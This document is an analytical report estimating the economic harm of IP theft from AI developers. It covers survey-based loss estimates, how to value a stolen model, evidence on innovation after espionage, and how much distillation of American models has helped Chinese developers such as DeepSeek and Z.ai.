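Another way to check the lower figure is to work out the loss per victim. About 1.4 million British businesses have employees, and 0.5% of them is 7,000. If those 7,000 businesses lost £1 billion in total, each lost about £140,000 on average. In the 2025/2026 survey, businesses that had suffered actual harm reported a median cost of £560 for their worst incident, and only one in 20 reported a cost of £15,000 or more.

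Thefts of IP may be among the rare expensive cases, and a manager answering a survey may not think of sales the company will lose next year. Still, the gap suggests that the method uses mismatched figures. The 16-point fall comes from attacks serious enough to enter a database of publicly known incidents, while the 0.5% comes from a survey in which most incidents were minor.

### Older and larger estimates

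In 2011, *The Cost of Cyber Crime*, by the security company Detica and the Cabinet Office, estimated that cyber crime cost Britain £27 billion a year, including £9.2 billion from IP theft. According to Alma Economics, Detica's analysts estimated the probability of theft and applied it to British companies' research spending and income from IP, rather than counting cases. Software and computer services was one of four industries that appeared to lose more than £1 billion each.

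With this method, doubling the assumed probability doubles the estimated loss. Detica described its results as an illustrative guide based on "assumptions and informed judgements". It also disclosed that it sold protection against cyber attacks, though it said this had not influenced its aims.

Other security experts were sceptical the day the report came out. ITPro's *Does cyber crime really cost £27 billion a year?* quoted Mikko Hyppönen of F-Secure, who found the total "very high", and Graham Cluley of Sophos, who thought Detica had given too little detail about its method and wanted a proper system for reporting cyber crime before anybody estimated its cost. Earlier that week the security company Symantec had published an estimate of £1.9 billion, about a fourteenth of Detica's. F-Secure and Sophos also sold security software and stood to gain from public alarm, which makes their employees'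 doubts more persuasive.

American figures are larger still. US officials often say that IP theft costs the United States between $225 billion and $600 billion a year, and the FBI printed that range in a leaflet warning companies about China. The range comes from a 2017 report by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by former officials. The commission added together the costs of counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets, and included theft by people from every country.

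Trade secrets account for most of the total, at $180 billion to $540 billion. The commission got these numbers by taking 1% and 3% of an $18 trillion economy. The percentages came from a 2014 report by the accountancy firm PwC and the non-profit group CREATe.org. They had looked at the size of other illicit activities, including tax evasion, corruption and drug trafficking, and reasoned that trade secret theft might be on a similar scale, so neither the percentages nor the commission's figures came from counting thefts.

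The American range therefore rests mostly on an analogy with other crimes. If Britain lost the same share of its GDP to trade secret theft, the cost would be between £28 billion and £86 billion a year, or at least 28 times the lower British estimate. American companies may well have more secrets worth stealing, and the American figure includes theft by employees as well as hackers, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a large gap.

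In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes for Congress, tried to trace three official estimates of what counterfeiting cost American industry. It couldn't find a study behind any of them. One was an FBI figure of $200 billion to $250 billion a year, which newspapers, lobbyists and other agencies had been repeating for years. FBI officials had no record of where it came from.

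The GAO also explained that a better study would be difficult because the result depends heavily on how many buyers of fakes would otherwise have bought the genuine product. Somebody who pays $20 for a copied handbag probably wouldn't have paid $2,000 for the original, so counting the purchase as a lost sale of $2,000 exaggerates the harm. An AI developer can easily make the same error if a thief sells its model at a tenth of the price.

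### Why no estimate isolates AI

An official could try to scale the British estimate down to the AI sector, which contributed £11.8 billion to the economy in 2024, according to the government's study of the sector. If 0.5% of AI companies suffered a theft and lost 16% of their output, the yearly cost would be about £9 million.

That answer to Graeme Downie's question deserves very little confidence. Like the earlier estimate of at most 29 victims a year, it is based on the assumption that AI companies are no more tempting to thieves than other businesses. The sales data end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, so they cover almost none of the period in which AI models became valuable. Of the 93 attacks for which the industry is known, only seven hit companies in information and communication, the category that includes most software firms.

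Averages are also a poor guide when one loss could exceed all the others combined. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a theft that costs a British developer £1 billion. The average loss would be £20 million a year, more than twice the £9 million. But in most decades no such theft would happen, so a sample of past attacks would probably show no sign of the danger.

The method also works poorly for fast-growing companies. Mercor's revenue grew fivefold in six months in 2025. If a theft had cut that growth by 16 percentage points, nobody could have detected the difference. Many young AI companies have hardly any sales to lose, even when investors value their research at hundreds of millions of pounds.

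A proper estimate for AI would have to combine at least four quantities:

expected loss = number of thefts × chance that the thief can use what it took × yearly loss if it does × years the advantage lasts

For example, suppose there are four thefts a year, a 25% chance of use, a yearly loss of £50 million and an advantage lasting 18 months. The expected loss is then £75 million. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured any of them for Britain. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the estimate could be up to 81 times too high or too low, though some of the errors would usually cancel out.

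Better records could narrow the uncertainty. For each known theft, an official estimating the loss would need to know which files the thief took, who had them afterwards, whether that person or company had the chips and engineers to use them, and when the developer released something better. The incident database behind the British estimate doesn't even record whether each attack succeeded.

### What a stolen model is worth

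The yearly loss is the hardest quantity in that equation to measure. An accountant could value a stolen model by what it cost to build, by the profit its developer lost, or by what the thief saved, and these values can differ by hundreds of millions of pounds.

The illustrative figures in this table are for a hypothetical developer that spent £500 million on a model. The final training run cost £100 million, and the rest went on data, experiments and failed attempts. Finding one of the developer's training methods cost £20 million.

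| Theft | Cost of building | Profit the developer loses | What the thief saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign intelligence service copies the weights and uses the model in secret | £500 million | Nothing | Up to £500 million, but little if a free model would have served |
| A foreign company sells access to the copy at half the price | £500 million | £60 million, until a better model replaces it | Up to £500 million, if it could have built the model itself |
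| A well-equipped competitor learns the training method | £20 million | Unclear, because customers may have switched for other reasons | Up to £20 million, plus several months |

#### The cost of building it

The cost of building a model is the easiest figure to find, since the developer has the invoices. It is often large and can overstate the loss, because the developer still has its model after a theft. Cost is also a poor guide to quality, because a model that nobody wants to use may have cost as much to train as a popular one.

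People also disagree about which costs to include. Going by Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI, the cost of a model could be ten times higher if one counts all the research that led to it rather than just the final training run.

The cost of rebuilding the model is more informative than its original cost, and the rebuilding cost falls quickly. If better techniques continue to halve the necessary computing power every eight months, a training run that cost £100 million would cost about £35 million a year later. A thief who steals a year-old model therefore gains much less than it originally cost to train.

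#### The profit the developer lost

Lost profit is closest to what people normally mean by harm. Calculating it requires an estimate of what the developer would have earned without the theft. Lost profit is less than lost sales, because a developer that loses a customer also saves the cost of the computing power needed to answer that customer's queries.

Alma Economics describes a case outside AI that shows how widely measures of harm can differ. In 2011 the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel stole technology from an American supplier, AMSC. According to evidence at the trial, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, about half its workforce. An American court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the maximum allowed, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million.

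The fall in AMSC's market value and the settlement measure different things. Investors were reacting to lost orders as well as to stolen technology, because Sinovel had been AMSC's largest customer and had stopped accepting its deliveries. The settlement was the amount the two companies agreed to after years in court.

Economists often use share prices to value thefts from listed companies. They compare how the victim's shares moved after the theft was announced with how they would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. Oxford Economics' *Cyber-attacks* (2014) used this approach, along with a survey and case studies, to examine state-sponsored attacks on British firms. But the approach works only if somebody announces the theft, and OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in quiet for more than a year. It also works badly for a company like Google DeepMind, whose parent has so many other businesses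 that investors might hardly react.

#### What the thief saved

A government worried about foreign competitors may care most about how much money the thief saves by stealing. That amount depends on whether the thief has the chips and engineers to use what it took, and it also helps set the maximum fine under American law.

The time that theft saves a competitor may matter more than the money. Releasing a model six months earlier could win the competitor customers who stay for years, or give its government a military tool sooner. Neither benefit appears in a comparison of research budgets.

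The thief's savings differ from the victim's loss, and adding the two would count part of the harm twice. If a thief saves £20 million and takes £5 million of profit from the developer, the developer has lost £5 million. The other £15 million is an advantage to the thief, and whether it harms anyone depends on how the thief uses it.

The estimated loss from Linwei Ding's theft from Google depends heavily on the method used. The loss is enormous if it is based on what Google must have spent designing the chips and software described in the stolen files. It is probably close to zero if it is based on Google's lost sales or on what Ding's start-up saved, because he never built a product from the files.

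## Estimating the effect on AI innovation

A theft can cost a company a lot of money without reducing innovation. If a competitor steals a model and takes half the developer's customers, the developer loses a lot of revenue, but the model still exists and people still use it. Innovation is reduced only if developers then build fewer new things or build them later. Graeme Downie had asked about innovation, so a figure for lost sales would not have answered his question.

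Theft can affect innovation in four ways:

- Developers have less reason to invest, because they expect to earn less from what they invent.
- Developers spend more on security and share less, which slows their own researchers and anyone who might have learned from them.
- The competitor that obtains the secret makes faster progress, and may go on to invent something itself.
- Users get cheaper products, and some of those users are companies that build new things with AI.

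Theft reduces innovation by weakening incentives and increasing secrecy, but it can also increase innovation by helping competitors progress and lowering prices. The balance also depends on whose innovation an official cares about. An American official may regard a Chinese developer's progress as a danger, even if it gives the world more good models. Most British AI companies build on models that others trained. A start-up in Leeds that spends £1 million a year on an American model could hire several more engineers if it switched to a copy at half the price. But the same start-up could go bankrupt if a larger company stole its data.

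### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that is better than any other. For each month the model stays ahead, the developer earns $250 million more profit than it would with no lead. These numbers are illustrative.

| Months of lead | Extra profit | Result after the $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2 billion | Gain of $1 billion |
| 5 | $1.25 billion | Gain of $250 million |
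| 4 | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| 3 | $750 million | Loss of $250 million |

If the developer expects a theft to cut its lead from eight months to five, it expects to lose $750 million. Much of that will go to competitors, and to customers through lower prices. But the developer still expects to make a profit, so it builds the model anyway, and the theft prevents no innovation.

If the developer expects a lead of only three months, it loses another $500 million and has no reason to start, so customers who would have benefited from the model never get it. The harm to innovation therefore doesn't grow steadily with the money lost. In this example, there is no harm until the expected lead drops below four months, at which point the developer doesn't build the model at all.

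A developer can't know in advance whether somebody will steal from it. If *p* is the probability of a theft that cuts the lead from eight months to three, the expected extra profit in millions of dollars is 2,000 − 1,250*p*, which covers the cost as long as *p* is below 80%. But research often fails. If only 60% of such projects produce a leading model, the developer breaks even at a theft risk of about 27%.

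Other assumptions matter just as much. If customers who joined during the lead are worth another $300 million after it ends, a three-month lead is enough. If a competitor would have caught up in four months without stealing anything, the theft shortens the developer's lead by one month, not five. A shorter lead may also push a developer to release its next model sooner. Economists have long known that competition can encourage research in this way or discourage it by reducing profits, but they can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

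The timing of the theft matters too. *Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) treats innovation as a series of uncertain stages. A competitor that learns of a promising result halfway through could finish first, leaving the inventor with no lead. Such information can be cheap to buy. The paper mentions a company that paid a competitor's research engineer $160,000 over eight years for research documents and secret adhesive formulas.

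### What happened to companies that lost secrets

The most worrying evidence comes from *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*. Kao and Tadepalli (2026) collected 164 publicly known attempts at espionage against American companies and compared the victims that had published financial accounts with other companies in the same industries. Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending had both fallen by about 40% relative to those companies.

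Spies might prefer companies about to decline, so Kao and Tadepalli also looked at 38 attempts in which the thief never delivered the secrets. Those companies had no significant fall in revenue or research spending. The comparison is convincing for revenue, but the numbers for research spending vary so much that the economists couldn't statistically distinguish the successful thefts from the failed ones.

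A 40% cut in research would seriously harm AI development, but there are reasons to expect a smaller cut. The largest revenue losses were in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli's preferred explanation is that a stolen secret matters less where it would soon have become outdated, though they acknowledge others. AI methods can become outdated within months. Victims also cut research only in industries with many competitors. In industries dominated by a few companies, as frontier AI is, victims seem to have had enough profit to continue their research. A small AI company with one valuable method doesn't have such profits to draw on.

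The economists also estimated that American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over ten years and world exports by 10%. If these figures are right, theft reduces total exports as well as moving business between countries. But the American figure looks too high. If only the victims shrank, and by about 40%, they would have to account for nearly all of their industries' exports. Kao and Tadepalli reply that the victims are often industry leaders and that spies return to the same industries. An earlier abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted in *The economics of corporate espionage* (2026), put the fall at 60%, and an estimate that changes so much between drafts is a poor basis for policy.

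Investors seem much less worried. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) studied 103 thefts from listed companies that led to American prosecutions between 1996 and 2020. Around the announcement, the victims' shares stayed, on average, within 0.5% of their expected level, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Shares fell further for some groups of victims. They fell by about 2.4% when the secrets were worth at least $12 million, and by 6% to 7% when a defendant was a company, though only seven cases involved a company defendant. Shares in companies that spent at least 10% of their sales on research fell by 1.2% to 1.6%, but that result passed some statistical tests and failed others. Leading AI developers spend far more than 10% of sales on research, so this group resembles them more than the average victim does.

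Surprisingly, investors barely react to an event that supposedly costs a company 40% of its revenue. Timing may partly explain this. Kao and Tadepalli measure from the start of the spying, while Searle and Vivian look at the days around an announcement that may come years later, when investors have already seen the disappointing sales. Investors also learn from news of a prosecution that the thief has been caught. Still, the two studies draw on many of the same court records, and the gap between their results is a reason not to apply either figure to AI.

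Neither study directly measures how many inventions the world lost. Kao and Tadepalli come closest, finding that victims were 20% to 30% less likely to patent anything between five and ten years after a theft. An earlier study they mention, by Filippo Curti and colleagues, looked at innovation after trade secret theft but covered only 52 incidents. Patents would be a poor measure of AI innovation because developers keep many of their methods secret.

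British evidence is even less informative about research. Alma Economics found that victims' profits held up while their sales growth slowed, which suggests that they cut costs, but it didn't establish whether they cut research. In its case studies, theft threatened the survival of some small firms, particularly when a larger competitor used the stolen material to make a rival product.

### The cost of keeping secrets

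Kao and Tadepalli found little sign that companies become more secretive after losing secrets. Victims filed no fewer patents for each dollar of research, hired as many Chinese science graduates relative to their revenue, and stayed in the Chinese market. The economists call this puzzling. Perhaps the companies already thought they were careful enough. They may also have tightened internal access to files, which an outsider wouldn't see.

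Lattanzio and Ma (2020) found in *Corporate Innovation in the Age of Cyber Threats* that companies facing a greater risk of hacking rely more on patents, which publish the invention. Other researchers can then learn from it, but so can competitors, which gives the company less reason to be first.

AI developers have responded to the risk of theft by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to check an answer, and blocking accounts may cut off some of them. Isolating researchers, as the strictest protection requires, would be a greater burden, and some of the best researchers might leave.

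Stronger trade secret law has a similar drawback. It should encourage research by letting inventors keep more of the profit, but it also makes secrecy more attractive than patenting, so other people may learn less. Searle and Vivian cite evidence that investors valued shares more highly when American courts accepted the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which can keep a former employee out of a job where they would inevitably reveal secrets. But investors care about the employer's profits, and the new employer's researchers may lose just as much.

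California's courts reject that doctrine, and the state generally won't enforce contracts that stop people from joining competitors. Several of the world's leading AI developers grew there anyway, so AI innovation evidently doesn't need strict limits on where engineers work, though this doesn't prove that weak protection helped those companies.

### What a thief gained in the Cold War

The best evidence on how much a thief can benefit comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses information that East German informants sent home from the West between 1970 and 1989. For each industry, it compares the flow of information with the productivity gap between East and West Germany, meaning the difference in how much each produced from the same labour and equipment.

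The productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, an industry that reached 50% of the West German level would have reached only about 43%.

Most of East Germany's benefit from espionage came from a few very good pieces of information, so the number of pages Linwei Ding took from Google, 14,000, is a poor measure of how much they could have helped him. The gains were also larger in industries where East Germany was already close to the Western frontier. The leading Chinese AI developers are similarly close to the frontier and have engineers who could use a stolen method quickly.

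Ciuriak and Ptashkina (2021), in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, argue that conditions in the two Germanys were unusually favourable, so the estimate is an upper bound for other countries. That seems right for most industries but less certain for AI. AI engineers everywhere read the same papers and use much of the same software, so a method stolen in San Francisco might be as easy to use in Beijing as a machine design from Munich once was in Dresden, though it would go out of date much faster.

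East Germany became better at making things that West Germany could already make, which is catching up rather than inventing. The study doesn't estimate whether West German companies did less research as a result, so it can't show whether the two countries together gained or lost.

### Measuring what distillation adds

Researchers could measure how much copying helps an AI developer by training the same model twice, once with another model's answers and once without. DeepSeek did something close to this for its 2025 paper on R1, using two copies of Qwen-32B, a mid-sized open model. The copy trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers scored 47% on a set of difficult competition maths problems. The copy trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's own larger models scored 72.6%. R1, the main model used to prepare those examples, scored 79.8%.

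The student improved greatly but didn't match its teacher, which fits the White House's April 2026 remark that copies don't reproduce everything the originals can do. However, the teacher in this experiment was much larger than the student. A company that already has a model nearly as good as Claude might gain far less from Claude's answers.

Nobody outside the Chinese companies can run the same comparison on their leading models. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, an analyst would need the company's original model, its private training data and the answers it collected, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS mentions limited measurements by Epoch AI, which found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular tests.

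Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles. CNAS notes that programming and science skills may be easier to distil, but also that Chinese developers may have worked harder on them because they are more useful commercially.

CNAS still thinks the benefit is large, because it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for such capable companies to run these campaigns for no benefit. That shows distillation is worth more to the companies than it costs, but it may not cost much. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whom CNAS quotes, estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic charged for output from its mid-priced model, they would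 have cost between $2 million and $6 million. A company would find distillation worthwhile at that price even if it saved only a few weeks.

The think tank also compared this volume with the data used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. It wrote that the copied material would be larger "by orders of magnitude" even if the three accused companies had shared it equally. An equal share would be only about 8 to 21 times as large, and the actual shares were very unequal. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges, so if they were of average length, it collected under 4 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. MiniMax made nearly 80% of the exchanges and collected far more.

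The NSA, CISA and FBI went further than CNAS in their September advisory. They called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' work and said it made development times "significantly shorter" and training cheaper, but they didn't say how many months or dollars it saved.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, told senators in April 2026 that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, but that public information doesn't show how much (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and said several other factors, some lawful and some not, were at least as important. She also said that Chinese engineers are innovative, and that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't produce a whole model.

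Toner spoke before Anthropic reported Alibaba's much larger campaign, so she might now give distillation more weight. The agencies' view also has support from a Chinese researcher, Wang Xiang of Fudan University, whom CNAS quotes as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". But Toner's position fits the public evidence better, because none of this quantifies the effect, and a company can depend on a shortcut for one stage of its work while doing the rest itself.

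Once a Chinese developer has improved its model through distillation and published the weights, other developers can learn from that model without opening false accounts. One campaign may therefore speed up many companies, including some in Britain and the United States, and a study of one company would miss this wider effect.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

If copying made DeepSeek's models cheap, the company's costs should reflect it. The well-known figure of $5.6 million for V3 is 2.788 million hours of chip use multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went to pre-training. Post-training, where another model's answers are often most useful, took about 5,000 hours, or $10,000.

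The American agencies wanted the true cost of distilled data included, but the data itself was probably inexpensive to buy. At $15 per million tokens, the DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic disclosed would have cost at most about $56,000. They took place after V3's release, but even adding the cost of a hundred times as many would at most have roughly doubled V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million.

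The agencies may have meant what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data itself. That could be a much larger sum, since it would include experts' wages and the cost of failed experiments, but the agencies gave no estimate.

The $5.6 million figure also leaves out ordinary research, which is a bigger omission. If DeepSeek's final run took up the same share of its research computing budget as at the companies Denain and Wu studied (10% to 23%), that budget would have been between $24 million and $56 million, before salaries. The $5.6 million therefore greatly understates the cost of developing V3, but mostly for reasons unrelated to copying.

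### The delay to GLM-5.5

Something like a natural experiment took place in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, which should have slowed Chinese developers down if they depended on copying. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story of 26 November carried by The Business Times, cited two unnamed people who said that the Chinese developer Z.ai had planned to release its next leading model, GLM-5.5, that month but hadn't done so. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

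New American chip restrictions make this harder to interpret. Since 19 November, foreign data centres have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). The rule probably isn't why Z.ai missed its November date, because the company was still training the model when the rule took effect, but it could easily explain any further delay. Reuters' source said that Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the rule could push the release into 2027.

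Z.ai may also have had ordinary engineering problems. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind its previous release, and large training runs often go wrong. The company has begun using a data centre with Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Switching chips can take engineers months.

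The claim about safeguards rests on one anonymous person, who said they were "partly" responsible for the delay. Someone close to Z.ai might prefer to blame American companies for a delay that its own engineers caused. But blaming the safeguards means admitting that Z.ai relied on distillation, and few people would invent that to make the company look good.

Even if the safeguards caused the whole delay from November to the end of the year, they set Z.ai back by only a month or two. In the meantime, the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. This suggests that Z.ai can make progress without copying. But a short delay can matter to the developer being copied. In the earlier example, two more months of lead would turn a $250 million loss into a $250 million profit.

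The delay may also understate how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, because the safeguards didn't cut them off completely. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work, and the company switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. The delay would presumably have been longer if every American developer had blocked the company at once.

Moonshot may depend more on chips than on distillation. According to Reuters' sources, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Cornelißen also cites a report that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Nobody has given a comparable figure for what Moonshot would lose without distillation.

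A better test would compare the release dates of several Chinese developers before and after the safeguards, separating those that rent chips abroad from those that have enough at home. The safeguards would be the more likely cause if both groups slowed down by the same amount, and the chip rule would probably be the cause if only the companies renting abroad did. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its story, so the data for this comparison didn't exist yet.
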